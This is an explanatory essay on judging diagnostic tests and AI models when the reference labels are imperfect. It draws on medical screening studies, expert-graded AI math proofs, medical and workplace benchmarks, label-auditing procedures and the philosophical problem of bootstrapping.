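Suppose 200 of 1,000 people have a disease. An old test flags 80% of the ill and clears 95% of the healthy. A new test does better on both counts, with 95% and 97.5%. If their errors are independent, the results are as follows:

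| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 152 | 1 |
| Only the new test positive | 38 | 19 |
| Only the old test positive | 8 | 39 |
| Both tests negative | 2 | 741 |

Researchers who use the old test as the reference standard can't tell which column a person belongs in. The old test is positive for 200 people, and the new test is also positive for 153 of them, so its sensitivity appears to be 76.5%. The old test is negative for 800 people, and the new test is also negative for 743 of them, so its specificity appears to be 92.9%. The new test seems to miss almost a quarter of cases when it really misses 5%, and the old test appears perfect because it is scored against itself.

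The new test also appears to raise 57 false alarms, but 38 of those people are ill and the old test missed them. BMJ's *Tarnished gold* (2012) notes that with real tests, too, a "false positive" may be a genuine case the old standard missed. *Evaluating genomic tests from bench to bedside* gives the example of genetic tests for cystic fibrosis, which researchers compare with the older sweat test. That comparison can mislead if the genetic test is better.

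As with a benchmark, adding more cases won't show which source is better. Latent-class methods can show this only if their assumptions about shared errors are correct.

### A fair umpire

In *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?* (2008), Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks proposed getting around the problem by examining the patients on whom the new test and the reference standard disagree, using a third source of evidence called a "fair umpire". The umpire can be imperfect, but it must distinguish ill people from healthy ones to some degree and must not favor either test. It could be the later course of the disease, the response to treatment, exposure to a known cause, or another test.

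In the invented example, suppose the umpire flags 70% of ill people and 20% of healthy ones, regardless of the two tests' results. It will then flag about 53% of the people only the new test flagged and 29% of those only the old test flagged. Although the umpire is less accurate than either test, it correctly shows that the new test's extra cases are more often real than the old test's.

Now suppose the umpire is a doctor who has seen the old test's result and repeats it half the time. The two rates become 27% and 64%, and the old test seems better. A biased umpire can reverse the comparison even if it is right more often than an unbiased one.

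*Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Diagnostic Scoring Systems for Childhood Tuberculosis* reviews checklists that doctors use to diagnose tuberculosis in children. Most of the checklists shared at least one component with the reference standard used to judge them, which biased the results in their favor.

Researchers compared tests for dormant tuberculosis more fairly by following people who had taken the old skin test and two newer blood tests, and recording who later developed active disease. The NHS's *Prognostic value of interferon release assays and tuberculin skin test* reports that the skin test predicted active disease about as well as the blood tests, once the researchers adjusted its threshold for vaccinated people. Most people with a dormant infection never fall ill, so later illness is a poor guide to who was infected, but it doesn't obviously favor one test over another.

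Doctors still have little guidance on when to replace a reference standard. White, Langendam and colleagues screened 5,396 studies for *When and how to replace a new reference standard for medical tests* (2026) and found only 13 that dealt with the question. Six of these established a standard for a particular condition, and five of the six combined several sources of evidence instead of promoting a single new test.

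### Knee X-rays and reported pain

Radiologists commonly grade knee arthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. Their extra pain might come from causes outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage in the knee that the scale doesn't measure.

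In 2021, researchers tested these explanations by training a model to predict patients' own reports of pain from their knee X-rays. They used data from 4,172 people who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it. Each person answered a questionnaire that produced a pain score for each knee, from 0 (worst) to 100. The researchers trained the model on data from 2,877 of these people and tested it on the other 1,295.

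In the test group, Black patients' scores were 10.6 points worse on average than other patients'. The gap shrank to 9.7 points when the team compared patients whose knees were equally severe by the radiologists' grade, and to 6.1 points when it compared patients whose knees were equally severe by the model's score. The model's score therefore accounted for 43% of the gap and the radiologists' grade for 9%. The model's score also accounted for more of the gaps by income and education than the radiologists' grade did.

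| Groups compared | Gap in pain score | Share explained by radiologists' grade | Share explained by model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 points | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 points | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 points | 8% | 30% |

The model also predicted pain better than the grade did within racial groups, which it could not have done just by working out a patient's race from the X-ray and predicting more pain for Black patients. Its advantage remained when the team sorted its scores into five levels, so the advantage did not come only from having a finer scale. A model trained without any Black patients explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for models trained on equally large but diverse groups.

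The radiologists may still have read the X-rays correctly. The Kellgren–Lawrence grade describes certain visible signs of arthritis, and a knee can hurt for other physical reasons, so a grade of 1 and a high predicted level of pain can both be correct for the same knee. The study corrected the inference that pain must come from outside the knee if the grade is low.

Judging the grade and the model against reported pain also favors the model, because it was trained on reported pain. The team partly offset this advantage by converting each grade level into the pain score that best fitted the training data. Even so, the model explained only 16% of the variation in pain and the grade 10%, so neither explains much about why a particular patient's knee hurts.

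Patients' later outcomes are better evidence. Among patients who started with the same level of pain, those with worse model scores were more likely to be in severe pain at later visits. Their Kellgren–Lawrence grades also worsened slightly more than those of others who started with the same grade. Some of the worsening in grades could reflect ordinary grading errors, because the team had also trained the model to predict the grade, to direct it to medically meaningful features. If a radiologist had graded a knee 1 when it looked like a typical 2, the model might have given it a worse score, and the next radiologist might have graded it 2.

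Patients' response to surgery would be the most useful test of whether the grade or the model's score is better. Doctors are more likely to replace a painful knee if its grade is high. Using the model's score instead would double the share of Black patients' knees that count as both very painful and severely arthritic, from 11% to 22%. The study couldn't show whether surgery would help these extra patients. A BMJ paper suggests that a new test may have to be shown to predict patients' outcomes before doctors accept it for diagnosis.

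### Hospital managers question the labels

For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) spent 11 months in 2019 observing how a large US hospital chose AI tools for radiology. They followed 23 managers, most of whom also worked as radiologists, as they evaluated five tools with high published scores. The managers at first took these scores as good evidence, especially if experienced specialists had supplied the labels. When the managers ran their own pilot studies, all five tools did worse than they expected.

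| Tool | Labels behind the published score | Labels in the hospital's pilot | Did the hospital pursue it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumor outlines | Experts' outlines, approved by a specialist | One specialist's outlines | Yes |
| Bone age from hand X-rays | Average of three radiologists | Average of two radiologists | Yes |
| Chest X-ray triage | Four radiologists' diagnoses | Two radiologists' consensus | Yes |
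| Mammogram reading | Biopsies | Mostly one radiologist's reading | No |
| Breast ultrasound reading | Biopsies or one-year follow-up | Mostly one radiologist's reading | No |

The managers looked for an explanation in the tools and then in their own labels. When they projected a specialist's outline of a brain tumor on a screen, they found patchy areas in it and disagreed about how to draw it. Several standards exist for drawing these outlines, and they give different results. One manager said of radiologists' readings in general, "is the radiologist right? We don't know!"

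They also found that radiologists labeling images for the mammogram tool had read each one without the patient's earlier images, so that they had the same information as the model. In practice, a radiologist who ignored earlier images would be committing malpractice. The comparison therefore tested the radiologists on a task they don't normally do.

A disappointing pilot can mean that a tool fails at a new hospital, that the hospital uses different standards, or that the hospital's labels are bad. The cause was hard to identify for the two breast tools because their published scores were based partly or wholly on biopsies, while the hospital checked most cases against one radiologist's opinion. A manager reported that the mammogram tool was wrong in many cases and the radiologist was wrong in many others. The hospital set both tools aside because it couldn't establish that their benefits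 justified their risks.

The managers pursued the other three tools without settling how accurate they were. The chest tool only changes the order in which radiologists read X-rays, so a false alarm does little harm. One manager thought the existing way of measuring brain tumors was so bad that almost anything would be an improvement. A model doesn't need to be more accurate than its labels to be useful if a doctor will still make the diagnosis.

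### Mammograms with three years of follow-up

Two studies from March 2026 compare a model's readings, experts' readings and later outcomes for the same patients. Google researchers worked with British hospitals and universities on both studies, which tested Google's system for reading mammograms. In the UK's screening program, women aged 50 to 70 have a mammogram every three years. Two people read each mammogram. An arbitration panel reviews their disagreements and, at some centers, every case that either reader flags.

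In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran the system on mammograms of 115,973 women screened in 2015 and 2016. They counted any cancer found within 39 months, long enough to include the next screening.

| When doctors found the cancer | Cancers | Share the AI flagged on the first mammogram |
|---|---|---|
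| At the original screening | 876 | 91% |
| Between screenings, after symptoms (interval cancers) | 336 | 25% |
| At the next screening | 789 | 25% |
| All | 2,001 | 54% |

The AI flagged more of the cancers than the first human reader, who flagged 44%, but it also raised slightly more false alarms, with a specificity of 94.3% against the reader's 95.2%.

If only cancers found at the original screening count, the AI's sensitivity rises to 91%, but the original screening process scores 100%, because a cancer is included only if that process found it. The roughly 280 later cancers that the AI flagged count as false alarms. A more complete reference standard can therefore lower an AI's score while improving its standing relative to the original readers. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, a Norwegian study, also found that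 another AI system looked worse in absolute terms when interval cancers were added to the reference standard.

The second study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), used mammograms from 45,602 women at two centers. When the AI and the first reader disagreed, a pair of experts saw the AI's marks on the image and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. The experts overruled the AI on 93 women who turned out to have cancer, and 80 of those cancers were found only between screenings or at the next one.

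Some of these 93 decisions may not have been mistakes, although *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026), a Google account of the research, describes them that way. Independent experts had recorded the cancer's location for 84 of the women, and the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of them. In those 36 cases, the AI was right that the woman had or would get cancer, but an arbitrator who examined the marked spot and found it harmless may have been right too.

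By the study's figures, arbitration of the cases flagged by the AI or the first reader spared about 3,900 healthy women a recall but missed about 120 cancers. That is more than 30 healthy women spared for each cancer missed. Whether this is better than recalling every woman flagged depends on how much harm a recall does and how much an earlier diagnosis helps, which the accuracy figures don't measure.

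### Did the scan show the disease?

A radiologist who said that a mammogram showed no cancer could be right even if the woman was diagnosed with cancer two years later. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Even with hindsight, they saw no sign of cancer in the mammograms of 82 of the women. Those cancers may have been invisible on the mammogram or not yet there.

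A scan may contain signs of disease that people can't see. *Next-generation AI for visually occult pancreatic cancer detection in a low-prevalence setting* (2026) describes REDMOD, a model that analyzes subtle textures in CT scans of the pancreas. Its test set included 63 scans on which radiologists had found no disease, from people who were diagnosed with pancreatic cancer months or years later. REDMOD flagged 73% of these scans, and radiologists in the comparison flagged 39%. For scans taken more than two years before diagnosis, the figures were 68% and 23%.

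The choice of scans favored the model because it left out any cancer that a radiologist had spotted the first time. British cancers found at screening favored the human readers because human readers had already spotted them. The ASCO Post's *AI Model Enables Earlier Detection of Pancreatic Cancer on Routine CT Scans* reports that REDMOD also flagged about 19% of the healthy people in the test. If it had the same error rates in a group where 1 person in 100 had an undetected cancer, only about 4% of the people it flagged would have one. In that group, a radiologist who disagreed when the model flagged someone would usually be right, even though the model finds more of the cancers than radiologists do.

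### When outcomes mislead

Outcomes are independent of both the model and the expert only if they don't depend on what doctors did after the test. Suppose an old and a new test are equally good, and each flags 50 people whom the other clears. In each group, 25 people are ill. Without treatment, 20 of the 25 would get worse, but treatment reduces this to 5. If doctors treat only the people the old test flagged, 5 people in its group will get worse, compared with 20 in the new test's group. The new test will seem four times better at finding serious disease because doctors didn't treat the people it flagged.

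In the mammogram studies, the bias could run the other way. Women recalled by the human readers had further tests soon afterward, but those flagged only by the AI had none until they developed symptoms or came back three years later. If a cancer grew too slowly to be noticed by then, the study counted the AI's warning as a false alarm.

Outcomes may also be missing. Researchers who rely on biopsies learn the outcomes only of patients who someone thought needed one. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* explains that mammography studies therefore often use biopsies for positive readings and two years of follow-up for negative ones. Follow-up can still leave the outcome unknown. Lebovitz and colleagues point out that a patient who never returns may have recovered because the diagnosis was right, recovered despite a wrong diagnosis, or gotten worse.

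Waiting for outcomes creates another problem because patients and equipment may change in the meantime. In 2023, Kelly and colleagues ran the AI at two screening services without letting it affect anyone's care. They first set its threshold using the older data, but it flagged 11% to 12% of women, more than twice the rate of the first human readers, so the team had to adjust the threshold. Although the old outcomes were sound evidence of how well the model read the 2016 images, they did not reliably predict how many women it would recall in 2023.

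A randomized trial avoids the bias from treatment by assigning patients to different reading methods before anyone reads their scans. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports a Swedish trial with 105,934 women. In one group, AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them find suspicious areas. In the other, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

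The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, and the other group had 1.76. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its goal of showing that AI support was not substantially worse. Screening found 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, and specificity was 98.5% in both. Radiologists worked with the AI throughout, so the trial supports using the two together. It doesn't show what a radiologist should do when the AI flags a mammogram that looks normal.

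## Expert graders, and disputes settled before scoring

Most benchmarks record an answer to each item before any model tries it. Nobody can do that for a proof, a business plan or advice to a patient, because good ones can differ so much. An expert has to grade what the model wrote, and that grade takes the place of the label.

### Referees for AI proofs

In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI systems on problems from their own research. For the second batch, in spring 2026, they collected ten problems whose contributors had found a proof of at most eight pages but had not published it. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran four systems on the problems without human help (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the others were academic systems that query commercial models many times and check the results. The systems produced 39 proofs instead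 of 40 because technical errors stopped ProofCouncil, a system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, from answering one problem.

One problem asks whether an equation with random noise can have more than one stable long-run distribution. The answer is no, and both ProofCouncil and ChatGPT claimed to prove it. ProofCouncil's proof was correct and took a different route from the contributors' own. ChatGPT's proof skipped the hard part of the problem by treating a theorem that holds only "almost everywhere" as if it held everywhere. Both systems would have scored the point on a benchmark like FrontierMath, which checks only the final answer.

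Thirty mathematicians met at Harvard for two days to grade the proofs. Two or three of them read each proof without knowing which system had written it. They judged it essentially flawless, called for minor or major revisions, or rejected it. A mathematical gap counted as minor if the referee was sure a specialist could repair it and saw no need to check the repair. The editors then combined the referees' reports into one verdict for each proof.

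They called 5 proofs flawless, asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to 3, and rejected 19. The number of problems solved depends on which of these verdicts count as correct:

| Lowest verdict counted as correct | Solved by at least one system | ProofCouncil | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | UCLA's system | Princeton's system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
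| Minor revisions | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Major revisions | 9 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 1 |

Abouzaid and colleagues counted a verdict of minor revisions as a pass. Many of the proofs with this verdict were mathematically correct. Referees were told not to grade a correct and comprehensible proof below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations. In one such proof, ProofCouncil followed a published paper line by line in places, down to its labels, without citing it. A journal would probably have rejected the proof immediately, but it counts as a success when the question is whether AI can solve the problem.

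Another answer passed even though it was incomplete. The problem asks for which probabilities a certain inequality holds, and even its contributors had solved it only for extremely small probabilities. ProofCouncil missed that result but proved the inequality for other values, such as 1/5 and 2/7. The referees could not have used an answer key to decide how much credit this deserved. They judged part of it to be new and asked for minor revisions.

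The referees sometimes disagreed. One called a proof flawless while another wanted minor revisions, mostly to its wording. They also debated whether to reject another proof or ask for major revisions. That proof relied on a claim wrongly attributed to the literature. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a long time trying to prove it themselves. Neither disagreement affected the number of passes.

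Even so, published totals differ. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, gives ProofCouncil six out of ten. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives it "six or seven", because some answers were borderline for the minor-revisions threshold. A later announcement from First Proof (2026) implies seven, which may include the problem ProofCouncil couldn't answer for technical reasons.

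Referees can also be wrong. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) argues that correctness is what referees are least able to guarantee when a proof is long. The proofs in First Proof were short, but the systems tended to spell out routine steps and rush through the difficult ones, which makes mistakes harder to find. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that Abouzaid considered the difficulty of checking the proofs one of the main findings. Including some deliberately flawed proofs would have shown how often the referees accepted a bad one.

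In the third batch, in October 2026, referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so a missing citation no longer affected the correctness score. ProofCouncil solved nine of ten new problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven, but only four of Astra's solutions had adequate citations. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and 0.5 was enough to count as correct.

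The negative scores reward a system for recognizing when it has failed. If a good proof earns 1, a bad one −1 and no proof 0, a system with probability p of being right expects 2p − 1 points from submitting, so it should submit only if p is above one half. Anthropic's entry declined to answer five problems and got three of the other five right.

### Written criteria and blind comparisons

First Proof needed 30 specialists to grade a few dozen proofs. Larger benchmarks use a model for some of the grading to make better use of their experts' time.

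OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) says OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians from 60 countries, who wrote the criteria for a good response. There are 48,562 criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. A criterion might be that the response tells the user to call an ambulance. A model then decides which criteria a response meets, and the total determines its score.

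The grader was OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the model's judgments matched physicians' about as well as physicians' matched one another's. It also reports that GPT-4.1 was one of two models whose responses outscored those written by physicians, so the model was grading its own work.

Another grader that matches physicians well can still give quite different scores. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested a smaller Google model, Gemma-4-31B, on 29,511 judgments that two to five physicians had also made. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Gemma's agreement with the physicians was 0.698, and the physicians' agreement with one another was 0.672. But when Gemma graded one of OpenAI's models, the result was 6.9 points higher than OpenAI's published score on the whole benchmark and 11.6 points higher on the hardest 1,000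 conversations.

Some of the difference may come from running the model again. But the physicians' judgments cover only HealthBench's 34 general criteria, on which Gemma was stricter than GPT-4.1. Gemma was more lenient on the criteria written for individual conversations, which its agreement with the physicians on the general criteria couldn't have revealed.

In the successor, *HealthBench Professional*, at least three physicians wrote and revised, in three phases, the criteria for each example. OpenAI chose the examples partly because its current models did poorly on them. As with Humanity's Last Exam, selecting for difficulty can favor examples with faulty criteria, so the extra review is especially useful.

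GDPval, another OpenAI benchmark from 2025, bases its main score on expert comparisons, without written criteria (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Its tasks come from 44 occupations and take a professional seven hours on average. Experts in each occupation compared a model's work with a professional's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. It did particularly well on formatting and layout, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy.

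Two experts agreed with each other on 71% of comparisons. An automatic grader that OpenAI trained to imitate experts matched an expert's judgment on 66%. Patwardhan and colleagues offer the grader as a cheaper option but don't consider it a full substitute for experts.

### What agreement with experts can show

The GDPval grader may be further behind an expert than the agreement figures suggest. The earlier method of multiplying margins gives a rough estimate if we assume that one piece of work in each pair really is better, there are no ties, and all errors are independent. Under those assumptions, 71% agreement between experts means that an expert picks the better piece about 82% of the time, and 66% agreement between the grader and experts means that the grader does so about 75% of the time.

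But experts who make no mistakes could also agree only 71% of the time, if they want different things from a sales brochure. And if experts make the same mistakes, a grader can match them by making those mistakes too. Suppose that in one pair of reports out of five, every expert prefers the more polished report because they miss a serious error in it. A grader that makes the same choices would match the experts on every pair but be right on only 80%. Choosing graders by their agreement with experts would favor it over a grader that catches every error and is right on every pair, because the second grader would match the experts on only 80%.

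A grader's agreement with experts shows that it judges as they do, but this is evidence that the grader is right only if there is separate evidence that the experts are. Evaluators should still report agreement, because a grader that doesn't judge as the experts do would need some other justification. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, calls for reporting it.

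How researchers ask for an expert's opinion also matters. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three people independently scored the same ten responses to business questions. The automatic score was within ten percentage points of a person's score 40% of the time, while two people's scores were that close 46.7% of the time. Yet when the graders were asked about the automatic grading, they rated 96% of it acceptable or mainly acceptable. Ten responses is a very small sample, but the contrast suggests that people will approve a grade they wouldn't have given.

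To show that an AI does more than resemble human graders, researchers need cases whose answers they know without relying on those graders. For example, they can plant an error in a document and see which graders, human or AI, find it.

### Audit, then score

A team led by Amazon built a benchmark for systems that check AI-written research reports. A sentence in such a report may combine evidence from several papers, and checking it can take hours. The team recruited PhD students with published work in the relevant fields and asked them whether the literature supported each sentence. A quarter of the sentences were hidden tests. Most of these were real sentences the team had altered to make them false, and the rest were narrow claims it had confirmed.

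Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, report that the experts judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. The team therefore stopped treating the experts' labels as final. Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* calls the new procedure "audit-then-score":

1. Experts label each claim and record their reasons.
2. A model judges the same claims. If it disputes a label, it must submit its own verdict with evidence and a written argument.
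3. An auditor, who may be a human expert, compares the model's case with the recorded one and decides which is stronger.
4. The team enters the accepted changes in a new version of the benchmark, and only then scores the model.

The experts who had written the labels went through three rounds as auditors, each time with a stronger model disputing the labels.

| Round | Model whose verdicts the experts audited | Hidden claims judged correctly |
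|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% |
| 1 | A general search agent using GPT-4.1 | 80.4% |
| 2 | The team's own checker using GPT-4.1 | 85.3% |
| 3 | The team's own checker using GPT-5 | 90.9% |

In round 1, the audited labels were better than either the experts' or the agent's own answers, so the experts didn't simply adopt the agent's. The agent by itself was right on about 73% of the hidden claims. Of the 63 claims on which only the experts or only the agent had been right, the experts settled 51 correctly, since comparing two arguments is easier than searching the literature from scratch.

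Some of the improvement may have another cause. The experts returned to the same claims in every round, and no comparison group rechecked its labels without a model's help. Also, 120 of the 143 hidden claims were false by design, so someone who rejected all of them would have scored 84%. An expert who only grew more suspicious from round to round would have improved too. Separate figures for true and false claims would show how much this mattered.

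The three rounds of audits together took about a third of the total expert time, less than the original labeling. Experts worked on 361 of the 621 test claims in round 1 and 182 in round 3. Huang and colleagues also had models audit one another, and the audited verdicts were better than those of the model under audit. They plan to use model auditors for most future updates. Because the benchmark could gradually come to reflect those models' tendencies, experts will check it again whenever more than 5% of the labels change.

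### Errors that nobody disputes

Under this procedure, a label is reviewed only if a model disputes it. In round 1, the expert and the agent were both wrong on 16 of the hidden claims, and the audit corrected none of them. These 16 made up more than half of the 28 errors left after that round. Later models must have helped correct some of them, since only 13 hidden claims were still wrong at the end.

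Medical researchers ran into this problem when they compared a new test with an imperfect reference standard and used a third test only on patients for whom the two disagreed. Statisticians call this discrepant analysis, and it is biased because it leaves errors the two tests share uncorrected.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and 50 of its labels are wrong. A model's true accuracy is 90%, so it makes 100 errors, and 30 of these match a wrong label.

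| | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 880 | 20 |
| Model wrong | 70 | 30 |

The model matches the label on 880 + 30 = 910 items and scores 91%. Auditors then review all 90 disagreements and make no mistakes. They correct the 20 wrong labels and keep the other 70, which raises the model's score to 93%.

A perfect review of every disagreement between the model and the labels has moved the score further from the model's true accuracy. The review raised the share of correct labels from 95% to 97%, but it corrected only the wrong labels that had counted against the model and left those that counted in its favor. In general, the model's score after such a review is a + c, where a is its true accuracy and c is the share of items on which it repeats a wrong label.

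The fair umpire that Glasziou and colleagues proposed is also used only on disagreements. But it is meant to decide which of two tests is better, and an error that both tests make counts equally against each.

The remaining errors can also put models in the wrong order. Suppose a second model is 92% accurate and correctly answers all 30 of the items with wrong labels. Those answers are marked wrong, which takes 30 points out of 1,000 from its score, so it gets 89% while the less accurate model gets 93%. Audit-then-score can fix this if the second model may also dispute labels. Its challenges would expose the 30 errors, and after rescoring, it would get 92% and the other model 90%. That works only if some model disputes each wrong label and the team rescores the earlier models on every new version.

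Huang and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they tested their checker on SciFact, an older benchmark of scientific claims. The checker disagreed with 29 of 188 labels, for a score of 84.6%. One of the disputed claims, that the gene CHEK2 "is not associated with breast cancer", was labeled as supported by the literature. The study behind that label had found no convincing link for common variants of the gene, but a rare variant is known to raise the risk. After reviewing the disagreements, the team estimated the checker's real accuracy at 94.7%.

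That estimate is generous. In 12 of the 29 cases, the team found that the benchmark's evidence didn't support its label, and it credited the checker with all 12, although those labels could still be true. Experts could settle only 10 of the other 17 cases. They sided with the checker in 4 of those 10, and the team applied that rate to all 17. Nobody reviewed the 159 labels that the checker had matched. If the checker and the label were both wrong in 8 of those cases, the estimate would drop to 90.4%.

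The remedy is to review a random sample of the agreements too. In the invented benchmark, 30 of the 910 agreements are wrong. If reviewers checked 200 of the 910 and found 7 errors, they would estimate about 32 errors in total and lower the estimated accuracy from 93% to 89.8%, give or take about two points of sampling error. Northcutt and colleagues similarly had experts check ImageNet pictures that their algorithm hadn't flagged.

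The reviewers should work blind, seeing disputed and undisputed items mixed together without the label or the model's answer. A reviewer who knows that an expert and a model already agree has little reason to spend hours looking for a mistake.

The reviewers also need to be good at finding mistakes, and the experts in Amazon's study were not when they worked alone. If the reviewers catch only 60% of the wrong labels, they will find about 4 in the sample and estimate the model's accuracy at 91.2%. False alarms distort the estimate as much in the other direction. Because only about 3% of the agreements are wrong, reviewers who reject 3% of the right labels will roughly double the number of apparent errors. The team could measure both kinds of mistake by planting true and false claims with known answers in the sample, and then correct the estimate.

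## Can a model correct the cases that earned it trust?

Suppose a model matches 930 of a benchmark's 1,000 labels, and its makers want to use it to look for mistakes among the other 70. A critic could object as follows:

1. We trust the model because it agrees with the labels.
2. Its agreement is a reason for trust only if the labels are true.
3. Using the model to reject a label means denying that the labels are true.
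4. So anyone who rejects a label on the model's word gives up the reason for taking the model's word.

Premise 2 is too strong, because agreement with the labels is good evidence that a model is reliable as long as most of the labels are true. Someone might test a new dictionary on 1,000 words he thinks he can spell and find that it matches his spelling of 998. He could sensibly conclude that he has been misspelling the other two, and this would give him little reason to doubt the 998.

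The model earned trust by matching 930 of the 1,000 labels. The other 70 counted against it, so rejecting 20 of them removes none of its successes. If the benchmark drops those 20 items, the model's score rises from 93% to 94.9%.

Rejecting labels can still weaken the case for the model, because the people who wrote the false labels also wrote the ones it matched. Twenty unrelated errors in 1,000 labels do little harm. But if 400 of the 1,000 labels are wrong and the questions are yes-or-no, a model that matched 930 labels must have matched at least 330 false ones, and its true accuracy is between 53% and 67%.

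Even 20 wrong labels can matter if they have a common cause. Suppose all 20 came from one annotator, who labeled 100 items, and the model disputed 25 of her labels. Her other 75 labels, which the model got credit for matching, now look doubtful too. The remedy is to score the model without her items. It matched 855 of the remaining 900 labels, or 95%, so its good record doesn't depend on her labels. Similarly, the 33 wrong labels that experts found in MMLU's Virology questions are weak evidence about the nine subjects in which they found no errors.

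### Checking a gauge against itself

Overriding labels can also make a model's record look better than it is. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel described this kind of mistake in 2000 with an example that Titelbaum retells in *Tell Me You Love Me*. Roxanne has never checked whether her car's gas gauge works. She sees that it reads "F", concludes that the tank is full, and notes that the gauge and the tank match. After many days of this, she concludes from her perfect record of matches that the gauge is reliable.

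Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Vogel used it to argue against reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. If Roxanne's gauge happens to be reliable, every step of her reasoning is justified under reliabilism, although she never looked in the tank.

In 2002 Stewart Cohen argued that the problem affects any theory on which a source can justify beliefs before we have any reason to think the source reliable. In a later paper, *Bootstrapping*, he calls these "basic justified beliefs". Denying that there are any leads back to the problem of the criterion.

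Titelbaum suggests that Roxanne's procedure is flawed because it could never have gone against the gauge. He calls this a no-lose investigation. The investigator starts without justification for a claim, but knows in advance that the inquiry will justify the claim if it is true and will never justify the opposite. He compares Roxanne to a king who wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell true stories of his conquests if he has any, and to invent convincing ones if he doesn't. The king will hear convincing stories either way, so he learns nothing about the jester's love life.

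Human labels can test a model's reliability only if they are independent of its answers. If someone replaces every disputed label with the model's answer, the model will score 100% on the revised labels, whether it originally scored 93% or 40%, so the new score doesn't measure its reliability.

### Could the audit have gone against the model?

Titelbaum's test can be applied to the claim that the model was right in a particular dispute or to the claim that it is accurate overall. An audit can be a fair test of the first claim but a biased test of the second.

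In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), for example, two models looked for statements in summaries that the original text didn't support. People then decided the correct label for each item where either model disagreed with the original label, and both models' accuracy rose under the new labels. They could have sided with the original label every time, so each dispute was a real test. But a model's own disputes could not lower its score, because those items were already marked wrong. It could lose points only on items where it had agreed with the original label and the other model had not.

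| Audit | Could the model lose a dispute? | Could its measured accuracy fall? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer replaces every disputed label | No | No |
| People judge only the disputes of two models | Yes | Only through the other model's disputes |
| Experts audit a model's verdicts, with hidden test claims (Amazon) | Yes | Yes, on the hidden claims |
| Doctors follow patients for three years after a mammogram | Yes | Yes |

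Models can also judge labels. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited the labels of 612 medical questions. Most were questions that the leading models disagreed on or that all twelve tested models had missed, but the researchers mixed in 60 that all twelve had answered correctly. They didn't tell the auditor which group a question came from or what any model had answered, and it chose its own answer before rating the label. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the label, re-examined the 136 questions the auditor had flagged and agreed with the auditor on 125.

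This audit could have produced results unfavorable to the models, particularly on the 60 questions they had all answered correctly. But the researchers acknowledge that it relied on models throughout. If the auditing model has learned the same falsehood as the models under test, it will reject a true label even when their answers are hidden from it.

Roxanne's mistake can also happen when people do the labeling. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), crowd workers tagged excerpts from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Five workers tagged each excerpt, and a tag became a label if at least three of them chose it. Some groups saw a model's suggested tags, and a control group saw none. Workers who saw suggestions tended to adopt them, which changed the labels and raised the model's measured performance.

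Workers who saw suggestions took no less time than those who didn't, and their failure rate on comprehension questions didn't change significantly, so they weren't simply accepting the suggestions without thought. Tagging also required interpretation, so the suggestions may have improved some labels. But nobody could tell from the higher score whether they had, because the model was scored against labels from people who had seen its answers. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a simple precaution, which is to have annotators record their own judgment before they see the model's answer.

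### Holding some cases more firmly than others

A particularist can be more certain of some labels than others. She can trust a model because it does well on labels she would hardly ever give up, such as those for clearly written digits or cancers confirmed by biopsy, and then use it to question weaker ones. If she rejects a weak label, the firm ones still give her reason to trust the model.

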